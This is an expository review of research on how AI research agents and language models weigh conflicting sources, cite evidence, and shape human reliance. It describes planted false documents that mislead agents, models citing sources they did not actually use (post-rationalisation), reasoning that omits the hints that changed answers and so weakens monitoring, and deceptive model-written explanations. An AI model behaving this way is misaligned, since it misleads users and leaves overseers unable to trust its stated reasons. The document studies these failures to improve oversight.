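An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of five searches has a 67% chance of stopping before it completes all five. A larger search budget does not help, because the agent stops before using it.

Other tests support this explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it solved every task without the false document and 91 of 100 with it. In the ordinary version, a general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 or 64, but they partly revealed the trap. In at least two tasks, however, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that disproved it, so stopping early was not the only cause.

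Trusting a published summary is often reasonable, because most summaries are accurate and checking them takes time. In *DRNoise* the direct answer was always false, so the results show how vulnerable research agents are when someone has a reason to publish a false answer, as a supplier competing for a contract might. They do not show how often these agents are wrong in ordinary use. Newer models may check more carefully.

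### Whether models believe reliable sources more

An agent would be harder to mislead if it gave less weight to unreliable sources. In *DRNoise*, when a false answer came from a trade review, GPT-5.4 switched to it in 84% of the tasks it had previously solved. The rate was almost the same when the false answer was presented as an official audit report, but fell to 54% when it came from a hesitant anonymous forum post.

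Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as how many pupils a country had per teacher in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site had reported a figure, and asked for its answer again. The figure was either the true value or a third, half, twice or three times that value. The 132 sites were real and varied in reliability and popularity.

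If *P*₁ is the model's first answer and *P*₂ its second, the size of the revision is

Δ = |*P*₁ − *P*₂|

"Source discernment" is the rank correlation between Δ and the reliability of the source. It is positive if the model tends to revise its answer more for reliable sites and zero if reliability makes no difference. "Truth discernment" is the correlation between Δ and the improvement that the claim offers. For a true value *T* and a claimed value *C*, this is

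improvement = |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|

If the true figure is 40 pupils per teacher and the model first answers 60, adopting a claim of 40 would reduce its error by 20 (an improvement of 20), and adopting a claim of 80 would increase it by 20 (an improvement of −20). A discerning model would revise its answer more for the first claim. The two measures correspond roughly to the letter and number of the Admiralty code, which rates the source and content of an intelligence report separately.

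Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model. When a reliable and an unreliable site made the same claim, the models revised more for the reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity affected revisions about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models were better at recognising true claims but no better at recognising reliable sources.

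The experiment assigned claims to sites regardless of reliability, so the reliable sites gave wrong figures just as often as the others. This separates the effect of the source from that of the claim, but a good newspaper would rarely report three times the true figure. If a model can already produce roughly the right answer, it is reasonable for it to reject such a figure from any source. A site's general reputation may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on teacher numbers. The near-zero scores therefore show that the models made little use of reputation, but they don't establish how much use would have been appropriate.

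#### When the reliability is stated

A model does not need to know a source's reputation if someone states how often the source is right. Suppose a source picks the correct option in a four-option question with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If it names option B, the odds that B is correct should be multiplied by

*r* / [(1 − *r*)/3] = 3*r*/(1 − *r*)

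A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of B by 7. At 25%, the hint leaves the odds unchanged, so it carries no information. Below 25%, it counts against B.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that two small models became considerably more likely to choose the option a source suggested, even when the prompt gave that source's accuracy as 25% or zero. A hint from "my dog" had nearly the same effect as one from "my friend". The models responded correctly when told directly that an option was wrong, so they seem to have had trouble working out what a low accuracy implies.

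Models differ widely in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong hint and described its source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. On its measure of how often models followed the hint, a Gemma model scored 1% at the lowest stated reliability and 59% at the highest, while Qwen3-32B scored 27% and 26%. Gemma's 59% may be reasonable, because a source that is right 90% of the time deserves a lot of weight. Qwen's scores are harder to defend, since the stated reliability made almost no difference.

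#### Preferences that repetition can reverse

Models seem to distinguish between broad types of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This is compatible with the weak source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues found, because telling a government registry from a stranger's username takes much less knowledge than ranking 132 news sites, and the models had no earlier information about the invented facts.

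But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences, even though a copy adds no evidence. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. When the researchers added the option "can't be answered", most of the models still usually chose one of the two tables, although nothing in the tables showed which was right.

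### Rating sources before answering

One remedy is to make the model rate a source before using the source's claim. When Ashkinaze and colleagues did this, source discernment rose to 0.089, which is still very low. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with an established reliability score. The size of the models' revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore misjudged some sources and only partly applied their own judgements.

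A separate program can apply the ratings more consistently. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight

Multiplying similarity by weight gives a blog post with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 a score of 0.45, so it ranks below a medical guideline with a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, which scores 0.63. In a small test on 120 health documents, with labels identifying the untrustworthy sources, the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. On the open web, someone would have to supply those labels, and a false page could imitate a trustworthy one.

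Weighting a whole source also gives every sentence in it the same credit. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits documents into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model rates the credibility of each fact in advance. When a question arrives, the system combines that rating with the fact's relevance, keeps the best facts and links them into a chain that leads to the answer. The method outperformed earlier ones on three sets of questions whose documents contained planted falsehoods. It can catch one altered sentence in an otherwise good article, but the model needs some basis for doubting that sentence, which it may not have for a private record such as a delivery date.

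Another option is to have the model search only a collection that people have checked. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a curated collection can't cover every question, while the open web covers almost any question but with material of uneven quality. A hospital could reasonably restrict a dosing assistant to approved guidelines and have it decline to answer questions the guidelines don't cover.

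Removing a bad document is often not enough, because the answer may depend on information the document should have contained. On questions that required several facts, Pu's system answered 68% correctly when it removed weak passages and searched for replacements, and 63% when it only removed them.

### Scoring conflict claim by claim

Common measures of factual accuracy count a claim as supported if any retrieved document supports it, even if others contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose checking each claim against each document:

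1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. For every claim, it labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. The program calculates the share of claims with both supporting and contradicting documents.
4. For each claim, it also divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim, and averages the results.

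Suppose an answer makes four claims. Three documents support the first claim and one contradicts it, while the other three claims have only supporting documents. The share of claims in conflict is 1/4, and the average ratio of contradicting documents to all documents per claim is (1/4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.06. Lower scores are better, and a model can lower them by qualifying its claims. In the paper's example, two documents support the claim that everyone should get vaccinated and two contradict it. If the claim mentions exceptions such as severe allergies, all four documents support it.

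On 2,293 test cases, the method was 93% accurate at identifying whether a claim was in conflict. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from conflicting documents, 51% of its claims were in conflict. Instructing it to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement reduced this only to 50%. However, the measure may miss some improvement, because a sentence that openly presents a disagreement, such as "A reports a benefit, but B does not", may be split into two claims that each count as being in conflict.

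Showing the model the detected conflicts and asking it to answer again worked better. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the researchers only told it to weigh the evidence carefully. Three other models gained 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. On questions with detected conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

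A model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer after seeing several official-looking documents that contradicted it. The error came from counting documents without weighing their reliability. ConflictScore also treats all documents alike, so it can flag a disagreement but not show which side is more credible. Having a model first rate the documents' trustworthiness added less than 0.2 points in a preliminary test.

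### When to present a disagreement

The right response to conflicting documents depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) pairs each type of conflict with a desired response. The researchers found that models often handle conflicts badly, and that asking them to reason about a possible conflict first helps considerably but leaves much room for improvement.

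Some examples from the test data for ConflictScore show why a model should not handle every conflict between sources the same way. Documents give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they date from different years, so a model should give the latest figure and its date. People disagree about whether endlessly scrolling web pages are good design, so a model should present both views. But if someone has altered a document so that it gives the wrong founding year for a university, presenting both years as equally likely would mislead the reader. The model should give the better-supported year, mention the other and explain why it rejected it.

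*ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a suitable format. The answer relies on the most credible sources, but it also points out the conflict, names the sources and states how confident the system is. For the penicillin decision discussed earlier, an assistant could write:

> I recommend avoiding penicillin for now. The hospital's five-year-old record lists no allergies, but the patient's pharmacist reports a reaction last year, and I relied on the pharmacist's report because it is more recent. Could you check the date of birth on it? If it concerns someone else, the main reason to avoid penicillin no longer applies.

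This lets the doctor act without hiding the disagreement.

### Whether the citation supports the claim

An answer with citations looks justified, but the cited pages may not support its claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports written by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. The page supported the specific claim less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

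Citations became less accurate when models were allowed to search more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

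The test may be too strict because the checking program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the earlier uncited sentences, including some that the model may not have meant to cite. This could lower the scores, but it does not easily explain why they fell so far as the agents searched more.

### Whether the cited source produced the answer

A citation may support a claim without showing where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause it. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it writes this from memory, then finds a retrieved document that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks exactly like a faithful one. The researchers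 call this post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57% of citations. Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, which makes their citations unfaithful by design.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls. They asked a model which actor played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

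Planted words like these attracted the citation for 14% and 15% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. When the researchers removed the planted words, the model went back to its original citations, so the words had caused the change. Three agents that other developers had trained from the same model did no better. They were trained with rewards for correct answers, which don't depend on whether a model cites the source it used. The study could have detected a difference of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

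These rates measure how often four matching words can change which source the model cites, not what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. They are good evidence that the model sometimes picks sources by their wording, but the original citation of the Ledger article might still have been faithful. The model was also fairly small, with 7 billion parameters.

#### Is a checkable citation enough?

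Someone who wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany has little reason to care how the model arrived at the answer. The reader can check the cited page and, if it is reliable and supports the claim, believe the claim on that basis. Wallat and colleagues accept that citations make claims easier to verify. People also remember a fact first and then look up a reference for it.

This is a good reply for single facts that a reader will actually check, but it is weaker for a conclusion that depends on weighing many documents. A model that settles on an answer and then looks for support may cite the one page that agrees and leave out four that do not. Each citation would pass a check, but the reader would get a false picture of the evidence. Faithfulness also matters when a source turns out to be wrong. A hospital that withdraws a guideline needs to find the advice that relied on it.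 Citations added after the model had chosen its answer would miss some of that advice and flag some that never depended on the guideline.

A correct citation therefore meets the first of the six requirements, to identify the evidence and its source, but not the third, to report faithfully how the evidence led to the conclusion. A citation that does not support its claim meets neither. It can also do harm, because citations increase people's trust in factual answers (Łajewska and Balog, *Trust Me on This*, 2026).

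### Stated reasoning that omits what moved the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, which might show what an answer was based on. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or a note that appeared to reveal the answer key. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Across 12 models with downloadable weights, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% to 90%. Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 using the same kinds of hint.

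A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part users read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap and warns that such omissions make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. The keyword counts probably overstate how often the reasoning discloses a hint's influence, because it can mention a hint without stating that the hint changed the answer. The measured rates also depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases.

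A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor doesn't need a perfect account of how the model reached its answer, only one that tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. A reviewer learns something important if the reasoning mentions that an answer came from an anonymous post, but can't conclude from the lack of such a mention that the model didn't use one.

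A more dependable test is to remove a piece of evidence and see whether the answer changes, as with hand-built arguments. If removing the trade review in the supplier task changes the answer from Orison Fabrication to Brindle Components, the first answer depended on that review, whatever the model cited or wrote in its reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the review was not necessary, and the answer could have come from another document or from the model's training. Testing every source takes many extra runs, so this method suits the choice of a supplier or a drug better than a casual question.

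## Whether people trust such systems to the right degree

A justification that meets all six requirements does no good if the doctor follows the advice without reading the reasons, or ignores the advice because the last recommendation was wrong. Experiments have tested how people use explanations and uncertainty estimates, and the results are less encouraging than designers had hoped.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to fail

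Trust is a person's belief that a system's outputs are correct or useful, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's advice or letting it act alone. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) take this distinction from research on how people work with machines. Reviewers in that field have warned against inferring one from the other. A nurse, for example, may distrust a triage system and still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

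People rely on a system appropriately when they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting bad advice is called overreliance, and rejecting good advice is called underreliance. Tomsett and colleagues describe evidence for both. People sometimes let a computer's output replace their own judgement, but in forecasting experiments they lost trust in a program faster than in a person who made the same errors.

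More trust can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, since rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. If the developers then add fluent explanations that make the user trust the system more, the user may accept more of the 30 wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
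|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| After | 66 | 24 | 72 |

The user now accepts 90 answers instead of 70 and makes eight more mistakes. A developer who measured only trust or acceptance would think the explanations had worked.

Experimenters usually score advice against a known answer, which suits quiz questions better than decisions under uncertainty. In the triage example, treatment is the right advice even though most such patients do not have sepsis. If experimenters scored the doctors by outcome, they would wrongly conclude that most of those who followed the advice had relied on it too much.

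### The case for showing both reasons and uncertainty

People normally learn from experience when a system tends to be wrong. Tomsett and colleagues consider analysts who cannot do this because a coalition partner owns the system, the data differ from anything it was trained on, and every decision matters. These analysts need to adjust their trust quickly and separately for each case. Tomsett and colleagues call this rapid trust calibration, and propose that the system always explain its output and estimate its uncertainty. The explanation helps the analyst understand what the model has learned, and the uncertainty estimate indicates where the model lacks knowledge.

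The paper illustrates this with a model that identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. The model labels a vehicle, and the explanation shows that the model relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so suspects that the label is wrong. An uncertainty estimate might not have revealed the possible error, because the image looks much like the training images.

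Later the model labels a vehicle with a new camouflage pattern unknown to the analyst. An explanation could now mislead the analyst, since the model has learned nothing meaningful about such pictures. The analyst can tell that the label is untrustworthy only from a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The example is an argument, not an experiment, and it makes two favourable assumptions. It assumes that the analyst knows something about camouflage that the model does not, which is the only reason the explanation exposes the error. It also assumes that the uncertainty estimate rises for the new pattern, which current methods cannot guarantee. The explanation and the estimate could both fail to reveal an error caused by an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike, because the model's reason would look sensible and the model might be confident.

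### Whether reasons improve decisions

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether explanations help people use a system's advice well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises several of them. In the studies it covers, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could make people accept more advice without improving their performance beyond what confidence scores alone achieved, and Schemmer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped people accept correct advice but not reject incorrect advice. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that explanations can help people use advice better.

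#### Checking facts

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to judge a fact-checking system. Each participant saw eight claims, each with the system's verdict, its stated certainty and two clickable evidence documents. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and a third saw no reasons.

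| Explanation shown | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Participants in all three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, probably because they read the evidence. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants without explanations were the most likely to open everything (83%, compared with 55% and 57%), so the explanations seem to have led people to read less without making their decisions better or worse. Because every group had the documents, the experiment does not measure how much the evidence itself helped.

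Participants also wanted to know who had published the documents, but the researchers had deliberately hidden this information. Some judged credibility by whether a text contained statistics, a poor substitute for knowing its source because a false document could easily include them.

Sun's thesis includes this same experiment, so it does not add a second result on reliance, but it describes how the explanations of uncertainty were made. A program finds passages where the claim and the documents agree or conflict, and a language model then explains how they affect its certainty. The version that kept closely to those passages was more faithful to the model, but human judges rated the other version as more helpful. Developers who choose explanations based on what users like may therefore choose the less faithful ones.

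#### Planning nurses' shifts

Professionals also liked explanations that had little effect on their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 nurses and ward managers considered twelve suggested changes to a shift plan, six with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. Their confidence in their decisions hardly changed, although eleven of them called the explanations meaningful and useful.

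Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. With reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the advice rose. The researchers suspect that people took the presence of a reason as reassurance instead of checking the plan. That is plausible, but reading the extra text would lower the plan's share anyway. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. The researchers also did not score whether each suggestion was good, so accepting 4.5 of six could be appropriate reliance or too much.

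#### Answering quiz questions

The most favourable recent result comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which reports on two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%.

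Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an agent agreed with the players at 95% confidence while another disagreed at 80%. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because they trusted its citation more. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random. Better agents may write better explanations, or agents may cite clues more often on easier questions, so the citations may not have caused the 12% increase.

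The players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, habits that an unreliable system could exploit. Coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. Only the use of evidence was among both the best predictors of correctness and the best predictors of players' choices.

### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

People react to a system's stated certainty even when it is unrelated to whether the system is right. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers chose claims so that high certainty was equally common for right and wrong verdicts. Participants had no way to know this, and they accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

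Confidence scores were little better in the quiz. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. When players changed an answer because of the confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time. They cited confidence in only about 2% of decisions, and agreement between the agents in 55%. Agreement with an agent could also mislead teams. When one agent gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer in 64.5% of cases.

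A good estimate can still fail if people misread it. The nurses saw forecasts of staff absences and patients' needs, each drawn as a line inside a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was more uncertain. Nearly everyone could identify the days that needed action. But when asked which days were most or least uncertain, many pointed to the highest or lowest part of the band instead of the widest or narrowest, even though a note on the screen explained how to read it. The bands also lowered the nurses' average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants often could not tell which forecasts to doubt. One asked what to do with the uncertainty at all. Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict, which an interface could recommend directly.

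People may find probabilities easier to use when they are expressed as frequencies. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people rely on a model more appropriately. The triage system could display "of 100 patients like this one, between 17 and 40 have sepsis".

#### Hedging the right answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested hedging in words. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI model picks one from 24 similar pieces that the person cannot see. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked how they would respond to each of the model's moves. Only 36% of the moves were right. In the final column below, which is calculated from the acceptance rates, a decision is correct if the person accepted a right move or did not accept a wrong one.

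| What the person saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Usual message and a view of the pieces placed | 65% | 30% | 68% |

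When people got the usual message, they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Well-placed hedges helped further, and worked about as well as letting people see the board.

But the researchers placed those hedges using the correct answers, which no working system has. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves. People decided no better than with the description alone, and they became less willing to accept right moves. When a right move carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

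These figures come from a model that was usually wrong. A person who rejected every move would have been correct 64% of the time, more often than people in three of the five conditions. Misplaced hedges would do more damage in a system that is usually right, because people would have more good advice to reject.

### Why the results differ

One likely cause is the effort of checking. Suppose that advice is wrong 10% of the time, that a check catches 80% of the errors, and that each uncaught error takes 50 minutes to put right. A check then saves, on average,

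0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 minutes

It is sensible to make a check that takes one minute and skip one that takes ten. The findings on how often people check sources fit this. In the fact-checking experiment, documents opened beside the claim and most people read them. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people clicked. An explanation that points to the decisive line in a document makes checking faster, whereas one that only restates the conclusion gives people more to read without helping them check it.

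Chatbot replies often contain no link for users to open. Biswas and Lin studied real conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Among 368,644 replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant response, 32% appeared to invoke research, experts or another authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. Their software overcounts such appeals, and the records may have lost some links, but the gap is too large for overcounting alone to explain. Users asked for support or disputed the reply in 29% of cases. They asked for support slightly more often when replies were hedged, but the association is weak and does not show whether hedging caused the requests. The records also do not show whether users checked the claims elsewhere.

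Results also depend on whether the person has knowledge that the system lacks. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people followed confident advice more often than hesitant advice but did not make better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues explain that the people and the system had difficulty with the same cases. Knowing that the system's confidence is low is little help to someone who is equally unsure. The quiz organisers, by contrast, had commissioned questions for which people and AI agents had different strengths. Someone on the team, human or AI, had the right answer 81% of the time, so teams could gain much by choosing well between answers. A nurse who can see the patient has information that a triage system lacks, which is usually not true of a manager who sees only the system's summary.

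Having time to learn also affects how well people judge which agent to trust. Teams saw the correct answers as they played, and over the tournament they went from choosing the right agent 27% of the time to 75% when the two disagreed. They were still slow to silence agents that kept answering other questions wrongly, making 73% of those decisions later than would have been best. Analysts in Tomsett and colleagues' scenario would get few such chances to learn, and a doctor may never find out whether a patient sent home had sepsis.

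A warning can reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike, as the misplaced hedges did. It improves decisions only if it appears more often on bad advice, so developers should measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Measures of trust are a poor substitute. Warren and colleagues report that trust and acceptance of the system's verdicts were positively correlated overall but negatively correlated within every group. These results are hard to reconcile because the groups did not differ in trust or acceptance.

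### Explanations that deceive

If explanations can make good advice more convincing, they can do the same for false claims. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people. They rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some feedback only labelled the statement true or false, and some added reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model.

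A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not detectably less affected.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This could happen even if lies are no better as arguments, because honest explanations often agree with what readers already believe and so leave less to change. The researchers also selected the explanations for quality, so the figures reflect what a determined deceiver could achieve with GPT-3 more than the effect of its ordinary mistakes.

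Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support their conclusion, so teaching people logic might help. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, which people can detect only by checking the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could open the evidence, giving reasons for wrong verdicts did not significantly increase acceptance. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this result to access to the evidence alone.

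An explanation can also mislead even if everything in it is true. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, a longer time in the same job and a smaller loan would have led to approval. The bank withholds the fact that the model would have approved the same application from a man. The applicant could not detect this deception by checking the stated facts. Detecting it requires an auditor with access to the model.

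### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

All these systems recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which would instead help people test their own hypotheses by giving the evidence for and against each option and leaving the choice to them. People then have to weigh the options rather than simply accept an answer, and they see the evidence against even the most likely option.

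*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for pictures of skin lesions. The user picks a possible diagnosis, and the tool uses weights of evidence to show which features of the picture count for and against it. For the triage patient, a similar display would list the positive blood test, marked with its age, as evidence for sepsis and any normal readings as evidence against it.

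Such a display needs careful design because people combine evidence badly. Tomsett and colleagues note the well-known tendency to neglect base rates. A doctor who sees a positive test at the top of a list may forget that only one in ten similar patients has sepsis, and overestimate the risk. The display should therefore show the starting probability, the combined result, and the harm each kind of error would cause.

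Weighing options takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges this and suggests the approach for experts who have time to explore and are accountable for the result. Miller also accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at large scale. There is little evidence for the approach so far. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested it in an experiment and found no improvement in people's decisions.

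A simpler way to make people think is to ask for their own judgement before showing them the system's, as the quiz organisers did. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on food choices in which restricting access to the AI's recommendations in a similar way reduced overreliance, although people found it more demanding. On the crowded night in the triage example, the doctor could record "treat" or "wait" with one tap before the recommendation appears. This takes little time when the two agree, and a disagreement gives the doctor a specific reason to open the laboratory record and check the age of the sample.
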